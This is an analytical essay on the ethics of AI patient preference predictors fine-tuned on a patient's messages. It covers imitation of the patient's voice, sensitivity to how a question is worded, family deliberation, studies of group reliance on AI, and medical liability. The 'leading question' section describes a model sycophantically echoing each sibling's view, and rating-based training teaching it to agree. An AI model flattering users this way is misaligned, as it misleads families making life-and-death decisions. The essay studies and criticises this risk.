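Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the P4's prose has a problem besides its tone. A P4 improves on a PPP only if its prediction rests on the patient's own recorded values.

Marchegiani poses a dilemma for models fine-tuned on a patient's emails, messages and posts. If those texts contain something that bears on the decision, her family would do better to read it directly, because fine-tuning removes information about when she said it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Marchegiani would instead have software find and quote the relevant passages. If the texts contain nothing relevant, the model still produces an answer, using patterns it learned from general text before fine-tuning.

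Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived on life support. In one version, Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. The P4 correctly predicts that she would not want life support, but her family would have learned more from the message itself. In another version, Alice never wrote anything about illness, death or religion, and the P4 predicts that she wants to stay on life support. Her family would read much the same kind of sentence in both versions, with nothing to show that only the first reflects a view she had expressed.

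According to Marchegiani, there is no reliable way to trace what a fine-tuned model writes to particular items in its training data. Some methods need a great deal of computing power, and others work poorly when the model paraphrases. A PPP is more transparent in this respect because its users know its figure comes from other people's answers. But a family that knows a P4 was trained on their mother's messages may assume that every sentence it writes comes from those messages.

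Marchegiani thinks a third version of Alice's case is the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she had been telling a friend that she doubted this, while repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Far more of the training text expresses her old view, so the model would probably reproduce it. Earp and colleagues propose giving some kinds of data more weight in training, but that wouldn't help here because she expressed both views in private conversations with people close to her.

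The dilemma is weaker than it seems on accuracy, because it omits patients who left many faint clues but no clear statement. Suppose Alice made 20 remarks, each of which multiplies the odds that she would refuse by only 1.1. No relative would think any one of them worth mentioning. If the remarks were independent, together they would raise even odds of refusal to 6.7 to 1, or 87 percent. Real remarks overlap a great deal, so the true figure would be lower, but a P4 could in principle detect a preference that a person reading the same messages would miss.

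Earp and colleagues treat the fallback to general patterns as a technical problem. Developers can choose how much of the model to retrain and for how long, which affects how strongly the patient's own text shapes the output. They say testing is needed to find out how well this would work. They may be right, and a good test could show how often P4s match the answers of competent volunteers. But Ms. P's children could not learn from a high average match rate whether the paragraph in front of them came from her messages or from the internet at large.

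The evidence for high average accuracy is also weaker than it appears. Earp and colleagues cite a study that built simulated versions of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues then say that a P4 with something like 85 percent accuracy would do much better than most surrogates, but the study's figure is relative to people's own consistency. If, for example, people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68 percent, the usual figure for surrogates. Marchegiani adds that the simulations had the whole interview in the prompt, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of scattered messages through fine-tuning. She expects a P4 to do worse, though nobody has compared the two.

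### In the patient's own voice

A model fine-tuned on a patient's writing learns her vocabulary, favorite phrases and tone. Marchegiani notes that the original P4 proposal does not specify how the output would be presented, but that a first-person answer in the patient's style would be one natural choice. Ms. P's children might then read, "I'm not done yet, sweetheart. Let them try the machine."

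A family could find this distressing, and it could also mislead them. People write thousands of everyday messages and very few about life support, so a P4 would have much more data on how Ms. P talks than on whether she would accept dialysis. Her children can easily judge whether a sentence sounds like her. If it does, they may conclude that the model knows her and trust its prediction about treatment, which they can't check. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, describe the result as a model with only "the persuasive appearance of speaking on the incapacitated person's behalf."

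Marchegiani points out that another model could rewrite the answer in neutral language. That would remove the imitation but not the uncertainty about where the answer came from.

The way people talk about P4s may encourage the same mistake. Earp and colleagues have called the P4 a kind of "digital psychological twin." *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) traces the term "digital twin" to engineering, where it means a computer model of a physical object that updates constantly from sensors. A model of a jet engine counts as a twin because engineers can measure how closely it follows the engine. A P4 has no such connection to the patient and stops learning when its training ends, so if Ms. P changed her mind in the weeks before she fell ill, a P4 trained before then would not reflect the change.

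Annoni and colleagues consider three standards a system might have to meet to deserve the name. The loosest requires only that it produce answers that people who know the person would take for hers. A stricter one also requires that it have access to the memories and experiences that made her who she is, and that it act consistently across her work, family and social life. The strictest requires something like her inner experience. They argue that current systems fail to meet even the loosest standard.

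Their main evidence is a 2024 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog did better than chance at picking out his own answers. The study gives modest support to a general claim about what current systems can do, since it tested one older model on one philosopher. A newer model might do better. But passing the test would show only that the model writes like Dennett, which is little evidence that it could predict his choice between dialysis and comfort care.

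Ms. P's children would also have a harder task than Dennett's readers, because they would see only one answer, with no genuine one to compare it with. Annoni and colleagues fear that relatives faced with an imitation of someone they love might defer to it even when they know something relevant that it lacks. No published experiment appears to have tested this. The fear is plausible, though some relatives might instead find the imitation so offensive that they reject a correct prediction.

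### When the wording of the question changes the answer

A P4 might answer yes if a doctor types, "Would she want dialysis to keep her alive?" and no if the doctor types, "Would she want to spend her remaining time attached to a machine?" In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin points out that language models respond even to features of a question unrelated to its content, including politeness, punctuation and word choice. He cites a study in which models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the person asking was uneducated. If a P4 behaved the same way, a family's spelling could affect its prediction of what their mother would want.

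Starke and Jox compare P4s with human surrogates. If a son said that his father would want life support, then said the opposite when a doctor rephrased the question, the team would reasonably stop relying on him. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also susceptible to framing, and that only experiments can show whether a P4 is worse. That is a fair point about averages, but a doctor who hears a son contradict himself can ask him about it, whereas she will notice a P4's contradiction only if she happens to ask it twice.

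To address the problem, Earp and colleagues suggest that developers test candidate prompts systematically, combine the answers to several wordings, and offer users only prompts that have done well in testing. They also suggest that the system remind users often of its limits and that hospitals train staff to use it.

Offering only tested prompts would stop the two doctors from getting different answers by accident, but it would be harder to show that the chosen prompt was the right one. Sharadin notes that different prompts work best with different models, and that fine-tuning can change which prompts work. Each P4 would be fine-tuned on a different patient, so a prompt that drew accurate answers from the models of 500 volunteers might work less well on Ms. P's, and nobody could check whether it did.

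Developers could at least check Ms. P's P4 for consistency by asking the question in 20 ways and reporting how often each answer came up. If 11 versions produced "accept" and nine produced "refuse," the family would have good reason to ignore the answer. Twenty matching answers would be only partly reassuring, since a model that had learned the wrong thing about her might repeat it every time.

### A leading question

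The wording of a question can also reveal the answer that the person asking hopes for. Suppose Ms. P's son, alone with the P4, types, "Mom hated being dependent on people. She wouldn't want this, would she?" and it replies, "No, I don't think I would. I always wanted to stand on my own two feet." The next morning his sister types, "Mom never gave up on anything. She'd want to keep fighting, wouldn't she?" and it replies, "Of course. You know me, I was never a quitter." Each of them goes into the family meeting believing that their mother agrees with them.

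Researchers call this tendency of language models to agree with their users sycophancy. It is close to the reverse of automation bias, because the model repeats the son's own view to him instead of replacing it. He now holds that view more firmly because it appears to come from her.

The earlier calculation can show how much this would distort the evidence. When a surrogate and a predictor reach the same answer independently, that answer is right about 84 percent of the time. If a leading question made the predictor switch to the surrogate's answer in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, they would agree about 79 patients in 100 instead of 57, but their shared answer would be right only about 74 percent of the time. If the predictor always echoed the surrogate, they would agree about every patient and be right 68 percent of the time, the same as the surrogate alone.

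Nobody appears to have tested a P4 for sycophancy, so how often it would change its answer under pressure is unknown. There is reason to expect some sycophancy, since Kim and colleagues cite many studies in which language models changed their answer when a user challenged it or asked the same question in a slightly different way. Kim and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4o why a wrong answer was correct, and received an argument for it each time. They were seeking those arguments, though, and a model may answer differently when the prompt suggests that the user wants the truth. The models in these studies also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sycophantic. Still, the son's question resembles the ones Kim and colleagues typed, because he also supplied the answer and left the model to give the reasons.

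The way developers measure success could make sycophancy worse. Sharadin warns that a system designed to predict people's preferences accurately can also succeed by changing those preferences to make them easier to predict. An unconscious patient's past wishes cannot change, but developers could not check a P4's predictions against them, so they might be tempted to ask relatives whether the answers seemed right or helped them. Relatives would probably give high ratings to a P4 that agreed with them, and training it on those ratings would teach it to agree.

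Fixed prompts would prevent the son from asking his question. But Earp and colleagues also suggest that relatives and clinicians could refine a P4's predictions by interacting with it. The daughter could then point out that her mother left the church 30 years ago, which is a useful correction. Her brother could also tell the P4 that their mother hated being dependent, and any later prediction would partly reflect his opinion.

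## Disagreeing with a prediction in the family meeting

Suppose Ms. P's three children meet the intensive care doctor to decide about dialysis. The elder daughter thinks her mother would refuse it, the son wants to go ahead, and the younger daughter isn't sure. The doctor begins by telling them that the hospital's algorithm estimates an 80 percent chance that Ms. P would want dialysis.

Without the prediction, the doctor would probably have asked the children what their mother was like, and the daughter could have answered with what Ms. P once said about a neighbor on dialysis. Now the same story is an objection, and she has to explain why 80 percent is wrong with only an old remark that nobody wrote down. Her brother doesn't have to explain his view, even if it rests mostly on hope, because he can point to the prediction. The younger sister half remembers the neighbor too, but she sees that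 the meeting is turning in her brother's favor and keeps quiet. Eventually the daughter says that her brother may be right, and the doctor records that the family agreed.

That record could be very misleading. If the doctor treats the three children and the algorithm as four independent sources that all favor dialysis, the earlier accuracy figures imply about a 96 percent chance that they are right. But the daughter's real view cancels out her brother's, and the younger sister has only gone along with the others. That leaves only the algorithm's prediction, which has a 71 percent chance of being right.

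Nobody has observed a meeting like this, but ethicists have argued about several of the steps, and researchers have tested some of them on groups of volunteers.

### The burden of proof

In a 2024 commentary on the P4 proposal, Rahimzadeh warned that relatives might struggle to argue for their own view against a contrary prediction, because they would feel they had a greater "burden of proof". Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already carry this burden. Clinicians and families often disagree, and each side is expected to give reasonable evidence for what it proposes. A family that does not want to justify itself against a prediction can decline to consider it.

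Relatives already have to explain themselves, but many of their arguments with doctors are about medicine, where the doctor has most of the evidence. Ms. P's children are the main witnesses to what she would have wanted, and the doctor usually has little evidence to weigh against their account. A prediction gives the hospital its own evidence on the subject the family knew best.

At current accuracy, the daughter's burden of proof should be light, since a typical surrogate who disagrees with the predictor is right almost half the time. Others in the meeting may still expect more of her, because she is relying on a memory to dispute the hospital's percentage. Her brother may have much worse grounds for his view, but nobody asks about them because his view matches the prediction.

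Earp and colleagues also see a benefit in such disagreements. A surrogate who has to explain why she rejects the prediction might notice that her own emotional needs, financial worries or personal preferences are influencing her. This could happen, because surrogates often project their own wishes onto the patient. But when the predicted odds are so close to even, disagreeing with the prediction is weak evidence of a surrogate's motives. And if only those who disagree have to explain themselves, the brother, who may not be ready to lose his mother, would escape scrutiny. A doctor who wants to know about motives has to ask all three children. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict could be stressful for surrogates and want researchers to test whether it is.

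A prediction could also help a relative who finds it hard to speak up. Earp and colleagues give the example of an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and now has to decide for that parent. They think a P4 could help the child accept the role. Similarly, if the algorithm had predicted that Ms. P would refuse dialysis, the daughter would have had support against a louder brother. But a prediction strengthens the position of whichever relative it matches, so a predictor that is wrong three times in ten would strengthen the wrong person's position about that often.

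### The pull of an answer

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think the form of the P4's output is part of the problem. They expect families and clinicians struggling with a morally and emotionally complex choice to find a "quantitative and direct" answer so attractive that they might treat the prediction as decisive, even if its designers meant it as one input among several. This is a psychological conjecture, offered without experimental evidence, but it seems plausible. After a week at the bedside, an answer lets the family end the meeting, and a daughter who objects prolongs it for everyone.

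The prediction could also prevent a discussion of Ms. P's best interests. Without a predictor, the children's disagreement would suggest that her wishes were unclear, and the doctor could then ask whether dialysis would benefit her. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that a P4 would block this shift to best interests because it would seem to be the ultimate form of substituted judgment. If the daughter says that dialysis will only prolong her mother's dying, someone can reply that the meeting is about what her mother would want, and that they already know this from the P4.

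An estimate of 80 percent, or 55 percent, does not make someone's wishes clear. But a predictor always produces a figure, and a family could easily mistake it for an answer. Rid and Wendler's condition that the patient's clinical interests must also be unclear would limit the damage. The daughter would then have had a chance to make her argument before anyone saw a prediction. The concern is greater for a hospital that runs the predictor on every incapacitated patient.

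A relative can also accept that a prediction is accurate and still object to following it. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues point out that people are bad at predicting how they will adapt to illness. Someone might write repeatedly that she would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal cord injury, yet many people with such injuries find their lives better than they expected. An algorithm that perfectly predicted her stated preference would reproduce her misjudgment about how she would adapt.

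Earp and colleagues accept a related point from another commentator, Schwan, that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen otherwise. Doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs, for instance, merely because a morbid fear of needles would have led the patient to refuse them. The daughter's brother could therefore legitimately dispute a predicted refusal by arguing that his mother would have said no out of fear. This point also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because researchers score predictors against what volunteers say they would choose, and those answers reflect the volunteers' fears.

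### Paternalism by algorithm

In *Artificial intelligence paternalism* (2023), Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya responded to a framework by Ferrario and colleagues for predicting patients' goals of care. They saw a risk of paternalism in the framework and called for safeguards before clinicians use such algorithms. They also saw weaknesses in existing methods, since most of the living wills that intensive care doctors see are generic and lack context.

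Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications on AI predictors and found two related concerns, that AI systems could come to dominate the decision and that they could shift power from surrogates and families to clinicians. Half of the publications were commentaries, so the review shows which problems ethicists fear but not how often they would happen.

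"Paternalism" fits awkwardly here because it usually means overriding a person's choice for her own good, whereas a predictor is supposed to identify what she would choose. Following a correct prediction over the family's objection gives Ms. P what she would have wanted. But if the prediction is wrong, the hospital has imposed a treatment on her and attributed the choice to her, which is arguably worse than telling the family openly that the doctors know best.

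Predictions could shift power toward clinicians because the doctor decides when to mention them. She has little reason to mention one when the family already agrees with her, so the families who have to argue against a prediction may mostly be those who disagreed with their doctor. Even an unbiased predictor could then work in the clinicians' favor, because doctors could cite the predictions that support them and leave out those that support the family.

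### Whether an optional tool stays optional

Earp and colleagues respond to several of these objections by proposing that use of the P4 be voluntary. They argue that families should have a say in whether and how they engage with its output. If the patient is known to have wanted it used, however, the presumption should be to use it. Families who use it should receive counseling on how it works, and hospital policy should keep final responsibility with the humans involved.

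Earp and colleagues printed an anonymous reviewer's objection in a footnote to their 2026 paper. The reviewer thought that surrogates could feel obligated to use even a fully voluntary P4, and that distress among staff who believed a family was departing from the patient's wishes would add to this pressure. The reviewer admitted having no good argument that the problem was insurmountable, but called the P4 "sort of a Pandora's box" whose influence could spread widely and be hard to measure.

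Ms. P's children show how this could happen. The daughter would rather not see the prediction, but her brother would, and it is unclear whose preference counts. If she refuses, he may ask what she is afraid of. The nurse may already have read the figure in the chart, and when the daughter talks about stopping treatment, she may notice that the nurse seems uneasy. The hospital could also tell her, truthfully, that most patients approve of such tools. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent supported using a predictor if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2 percent opposed it. But most patients also want their loved ones to make the decisions, according to research cited in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, and this preference is especially strong in marginalized groups. These findings are compatible, since a patient can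 want her daughter both to consult the tool and to make the decision.

Earp and colleagues agree that the risk the reviewer describes is possible. They would introduce the P4 on a small scale, in controlled studies that collect data on, among other things, whether people feel pressure to defer to it. This is a reasonable start, but asking people about pressure will miss some of it. The younger sister who fell silent may sincerely report that nobody pressured her. Researchers would learn more if they also recorded each relative's view in private before and after the meeting, so that they could see who had moved toward the prediction and who had only stopped talking.

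### When relatives disagree with each other

In another of the 2024 commentaries, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Biller argue that a P4 used to question surrogates' judgments, or to resolve disputes among them, should be demonstrably more accurate than the surrogates. Earp and colleagues reply that an equally accurate P4 could still be faster, more up to date and less of a burden on surrogates. They concede that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is significantly more accurate.

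The accuracy that a predictor needs depends on what kind of dispute it is supposed to settle. The following estimates use the same assumptions as before, including that each source makes mistakes independently:

| Dispute | Chance that a predictor with 70.6% accuracy is right |
|---|---|
| Two relatives, each 68% accurate, disagree with each other | 71% |
| One relative, 80% accurate, disagrees with the predictor and with a relative who is 60% accurate | 47% |
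| Two relatives, each 68% accurate, both disagree with the predictor | 35% |

In the first case the relatives' answers cancel out, so the predictor would improve on a coin toss even if it were less accurate than either of them, and requiring it to be more accurate is too strict. In the second case the predictor sides with the relative who knows less, but the one who knows more is still slightly more likely to be right. In the third the predictor would have to be more than 82 percent accurate for its answer to be more likely right than the family's. Real siblings share many memories and mistakes, so two of them agreeing is weaker evidence than the table implies, and the threshold would be somewhat lower. Even so, overruling a united family takes a much better predictor than breaking a tie does.

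Using a predictor to settle disagreements between relatives also has problems. Relatives may be more likely to disagree about patients who were private, inconsistent or unusual, and a predictor is probably less accurate for those patients too. The prediction also doesn't show which of Ms. P's children knows her better. If the doctor consults it as soon as they disagree, she may never find out that the daughter took her mother to every hospital appointment last year while the son lived abroad.

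The siblings may agree about what their mother would want. Suppose the brother thinks she has a good chance of going home and the daughter thinks she has almost none. Both might accept that she would want dialysis in the first situation and refuse it in the second. A prediction of her preference would then favor one of them without resolving their disagreement, which is about her prognosis. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a paper on how AI might help to judge whether treatment is pointless, notes that some online dispute resolution systems use AI to identify where the parties differ, for example on a matter of fact. That might help Ms. P's children more than a prediction would, though a doctor could find out the same thing by asking each of them what they expect to happen.

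### How groups use an AI's recommendation

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a group catches mistakes that one person would miss. They asked 326 online participants to judge whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several US states have used. Some decided alone, and others discussed each case in a chatroom until they reached a consensus.

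The groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. When they did overturn a wrong recommendation, they were more confident about it than individuals were. In the chat logs, people used the algorithm as a reference point for their first opinion and as a tiebreaker, much as Ms. P's children might. Groups whose members had more varied styles of thinking relied on it less but were no more accurate. A larger or more diverse family meeting is therefore not a reliable safeguard against a wrong prediction.

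*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment that added a language model to argue the other side. Each participant first made a private prediction about the defendant. The group then saw an AI model's recommendation, discussed the case and voted. The AI was right 66 percent of the time overall, not far from the accuracy of current preference prediction. It was right only 48 percent of the time for Black defendants with few prior offenses, whom the researchers had deliberately left out of its training data.

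The devil's advocate challenged the AI's recommendation in some groups and the majority opinion in others. It either asked critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion. The version that challenged the AI and kept responding to people's arguments significantly improved appropriate reliance on the AI. Challenging the majority had no significant effect. This suggests that a clinician who wants to protect dissent in Ms. P's family should question the prediction without taking sides against the majority of relatives.

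The improvement came mainly on the kinds of cases that the AI had trained on, so the devil's advocate helped least with the defendants for whom the AI was least reliable. In a hospital, the equivalent would be unusual patients, whose families most need the help. The groups with the most effective devil's advocate performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. An unpleasant discussion would be harder on Ms. P's children, who have to go on being a family, than on strangers in an online study. A hospital that judged its meetings by how satisfied relatives were might also drop the devil's advocate even if it worked.

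Arguing against an AI can also make people ignore it when it is right. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared different roles for an AI assistant in an experiment. The devil's advocate role reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. A language model playing this role could argue as fluently against a correct prediction as against a wrong one.

As in a family meeting, several people in these experiments discussed an uncertain forecast about someone who wasn't there. The main difference is that nobody in the groups knew the defendant. They all read the same profile, so a dissenter had no information that the others lacked, and following the AI had no personal consequences for them. Ms. P's daughter has private knowledge and a great deal at stake, so she should be more willing to resist a prediction than the participants were. But she also has to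 disagree with her brother in front of a doctor, which may be harder than typing an objection to strangers.

### Getting the quiet relative to speak

Another type of experiment comes closer to the daughter's position, because each member of the group knows something that the others do not. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best candidate for a job, and a group could easily choose the wrong one if its members discussed only the information they all shared. Without help, 32.6 percent of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5 percent when a language model summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and played devil's advocate.

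The model in this experiment helped the groups with their discussion, whereas a preference predictor would give the family an answer. The result suggests that groups make many of their mistakes because someone has information and does not share or press it. Ms. P's younger sister, who half remembers the neighbor, has such information. The experiment cannot show which parts of the help mattered, and a hiring exercise has a correct answer that the researchers know. But even without AI, a nurse or social worker could summarize the discussion and ask the quietest person what she remembers.

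Other researchers have studied how it feels to dissent. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 96 Korean participants in groups of four, each with three senior members in the majority and one junior member who disagreed. In one of the two kinds of AI support tested, a language model posted its own counterarguments to the majority view, and the junior members felt less marginalized and more satisfied. A participant in an earlier study of an AI devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), described a similar relief: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another participant in that study doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

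In the other kind of support, the junior members sent their objections privately to the AI, which paraphrased them for the group and mixed in its own arguments so that nobody could tell who had written what. This was meant to protect the juniors, and they did take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tests the same two designs and may describe the same experiment. In it, juniors' average rating of psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed, was 3.17 when the AI relayed their views and 4.25 in the baseline condition. The seniors largely dismissed the relayed messages. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

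The AI had a different standing in the two experiments, which may explain why the seniors reacted differently from the groups that leaned on COMPAS. COMPAS gave a forecast that people had reason to think was informed, while the relayed messages were opinions in a chat with no visible person behind them. In a family meeting, the prediction would have a standing like that of the COMPAS forecast, and the daughter's objection would be more like the relayed messages if she let someone else pass it on anonymously. Her memory of what her mother said about the neighbor carries weight largely because she heard it herself and the others can ask her about it.

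## Who is responsible when a prediction is followed

Suppose Ms. P's elder daughter gives way at the family meeting. Her mother starts dialysis and dies three weeks later, still on the ventilator. Months afterwards, the daughter tells a friend that the prediction took some of the responsibility off her. She may mean that she felt less alone with the decision, that she stopped going over what she knew about her mother once she had seen the number, or that nobody can blame her if her mother would have refused dialysis.

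Supporters of predictors hope that relatives will feel less alone. Critics fear that relatives and clinicians will do less of the reasoning or be less accountable for a wrong decision. The daughter could experience all of these effects at once, and her friend could not tell from her remark which ones applied.

### When relief replaces reasoning

In a 2011 review, Wendler and Rid found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making treatment decisions, often for months and sometimes for years. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could ease this burden by giving surrogates another source of information, so that they feel the decision is "not solely on their shoulders." Nobody has tested this with families yet.

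Suppose the daughter was already leaning toward dialysis, because her mother had been glad about the hip operation, when she learned that the prediction matched. She would have good reason to feel relieved, because she had reached the same answer independently. If she had looked at the prediction first and thought no further, she might feel just as relieved but would have less reason to.

Asking a surrogate what would have led her to decide differently can help show whether she is still making the decision herself. If she can name something, such as a letter or a worse prognosis, she probably is. If only a different prediction would have changed her mind, then feeling that she shares the decision with the prediction has become a way of not deciding. This isn't always a fault, since a nephew who hardly knew Ms. P has little to reason from, and relying on the prediction may be the best he can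 do.

People can hand work over to a tool without thinking highly of it. In the flight experiment described in *Automation*, the researchers told students that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 percent of its directives were correct when 94 percent were. Yet on the six occasions when the aid contradicted the gauges, they followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. The researchers also asked whether the aid had let participants "off-load responsibility" for the gauges. By responsibility they meant the work of watching the gauges, which shows how easily people can confuse doing less work with being less accountable.

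Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer can create a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. Her main examples are weapons. She also draws on research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group, and thinks a computer probably becomes one more member of the group. She suggests involving as few people in a decision as possible. That may suit a control room, but a hospital can't leave two of Ms. P's children out of the decision.

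### How many surrogates want a recommendation

Some relatives don't want the doctor's opinion on the decision. ABC News' *End-of-Life Advice Not Always Welcome* describes a study by White and colleagues in which 169 surrogates from intensive care units in San Francisco watched two videos of a staged family conference. With continued treatment, the patient had a small chance of surviving, probably badly impaired and on a ventilator. In one video, the doctor told the surrogate to choose according to the patient's values, which only the surrogate knew. In the other, the doctor said that the patient probably would not want further attempts to keep him or her alive. About 56 percent preferred the video with the doctor's opinion, and 42 percent preferred the one without it.

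The doctor's opinion in that video was itself a prediction of what the patient would want, so the study is more relevant to preference predictors than most research on medical advice. It suggests that if a hospital opened every family meeting with a prediction, many relatives would rather not hear it. Doctors may not expect this. In a survey of US critical care physicians summarized by NEJM Clinician, 93 percent thought it appropriate to give surrogates a recommendation about continuing or limiting life support, although their reported practices varied widely. Hospitals could address this by first asking each surrogate whether they want to hear a prediction.

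The 56 percent does not measure how many would want an algorithm's prediction. A doctor who makes a recommendation takes on part of the responsibility. The daughter can ask the doctor to defend it, be angry with her later, or remember that someone who had seen many such patients thought it was right. An algorithm cannot share responsibility in this way. Its prediction can still comfort the daughter by giving her a reason to believe that the decision is what her mother wanted, but that comfort depends on how good the prediction is.

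### Whether the law makes a prediction binding

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that a clinical team might feel bound by a P4, partly because courts put substituted judgment before best interests when the patient's wishes can be established. They add that if the tool worked as well as its proponents hope, surrogates and clinicians might even have a moral or legal obligation to follow it.

The premise about courts holds in much of the United States but not in England and Wales, where the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decisions in the patient's best interests. The patient's past wishes are one of several factors the decision-maker must consider, and a prediction would be evidence about that factor.

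It is also doubtful that a court would accept a prediction as proof of the patient's wishes. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing" evidence of an incapacitated patient's wishes before her family could stop her tube feeding. Courts applying such a standard look mainly at what the patient said or wrote, whereas a PPP offers only what similar people said. Sharadin argued in 2018 that this raises a problem known in legal scholarship, that many people think it wrong to find against a defendant on statistics alone, even if the odds of liability are high. A P4 would provide stronger evidence only if it led the family to something the patient had written.

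Even good evidence would not transfer the decision to the tool. Substituted judgment is a standard the surrogate applies, and where the law gives the daughter that role, a prediction is something she considers. Someone could use the prediction to argue that she is ignoring her mother's wishes, and a judge might take that argument seriously if the predictor were 95 percent accurate, but it is weak at 70.6 percent.

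The argument, then, mostly fails at present as a claim about what the law requires. But Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues say only that a team might *feel* bound, which can happen even when no law binds it. No court appears to have ruled on a preference predictor, so a hospital lawyer would have to guess, and a cautious one might well tell the team to follow the prediction.

### Following the prediction to be safe

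Doctors may follow a prediction they doubt because departing from it looks harder to defend, which is called defensive deference. Once Ms. P's chart contains the line "80 percent likely to want dialysis," a doctor who withholds dialysis has to explain why, while one who starts it can point to the line. If the daughter had discussed dialysis with her mother and was 85 percent reliable, she would be right in about 70 percent of her disagreements with the predictor. In those cases, a doctor who sided with the prediction to protect herself would usually be giving the wrong treatment.

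Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors judge doctors in a similar position. Legal scholars had argued that following AI advice to depart from standard care would expose doctors to more liability. In a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the system recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce judged liability.

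Participants seem to have judged doctors more favorably for agreeing with the AI. Doctors who accepted standard advice also gave standard care, which may have helped them, but doctors who rejected nonstandard advice gave standard care too and did not get the same protection.

Jurors would probably regard continued treatment as standard in intensive care. A doctor who followed a prediction that Ms. P wanted dialysis would then be safest from liability, and one who withheld dialysis despite that prediction would be most exposed. A prediction of refusal would protect a doctor less. Doctors who follow predictions to avoid liability might therefore be pushed mainly toward more treatment. Rules like Missouri's also favor treatment, because they require strong proof only before treatment stops.

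In an experiment reported by Medicine@Brown (2025), mock jurors were harder on a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI system had found it. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient who was suing. That fell to a third when they also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Jurors can evidently take an error rate into account, so printing "wrong for about three patients in ten" next to the prediction in a patient's chart might make it easier for a doctor to defend departing from it.

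Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study by researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that mock jurors considered a case of suspected stroke in which a radiologist missed a bleed the AI had flagged. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75 percent of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53 percent if he had read it alone first and then again with the alert, although he made the same mistake.

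In Ms. P's case, this suggests that a doctor could protect herself without deferring to the prediction, by talking to the children and writing down what they said before she opened it. Doing so would also be good practice. But the jurors saw only a description of two readings, and a doctor could give the same impression with a hurried note.

Doctors may also expect blame whether they follow an AI or overrule it. *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* warns that juries may penalize either choice after a bad outcome. Stremitzer, quoted in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, still advises doctors not to follow an AI they strongly believe is wrong, because overruling it could prevent harm.

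These jurors all knew that the patient had been injured, and they read short descriptions rather than hearing a trial. With a preference predictor, nobody could show that the prediction was wrong, so a family that regretted following it would have little to sue over. But a relative who had wanted what the algorithm predicted would have a written percentage to show a lawyer. The pressure to defer to the algorithm could therefore be stronger than in radiology, even if lawsuits were rare.

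### Whether accountability makes people check

If people lean on automation because they feel less responsible, making them answer for their decisions might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000. Cummings reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. The effect depended on the kind of accountability. Errors fell when students had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, both of which they would find easier to justify if they had checked the aid.

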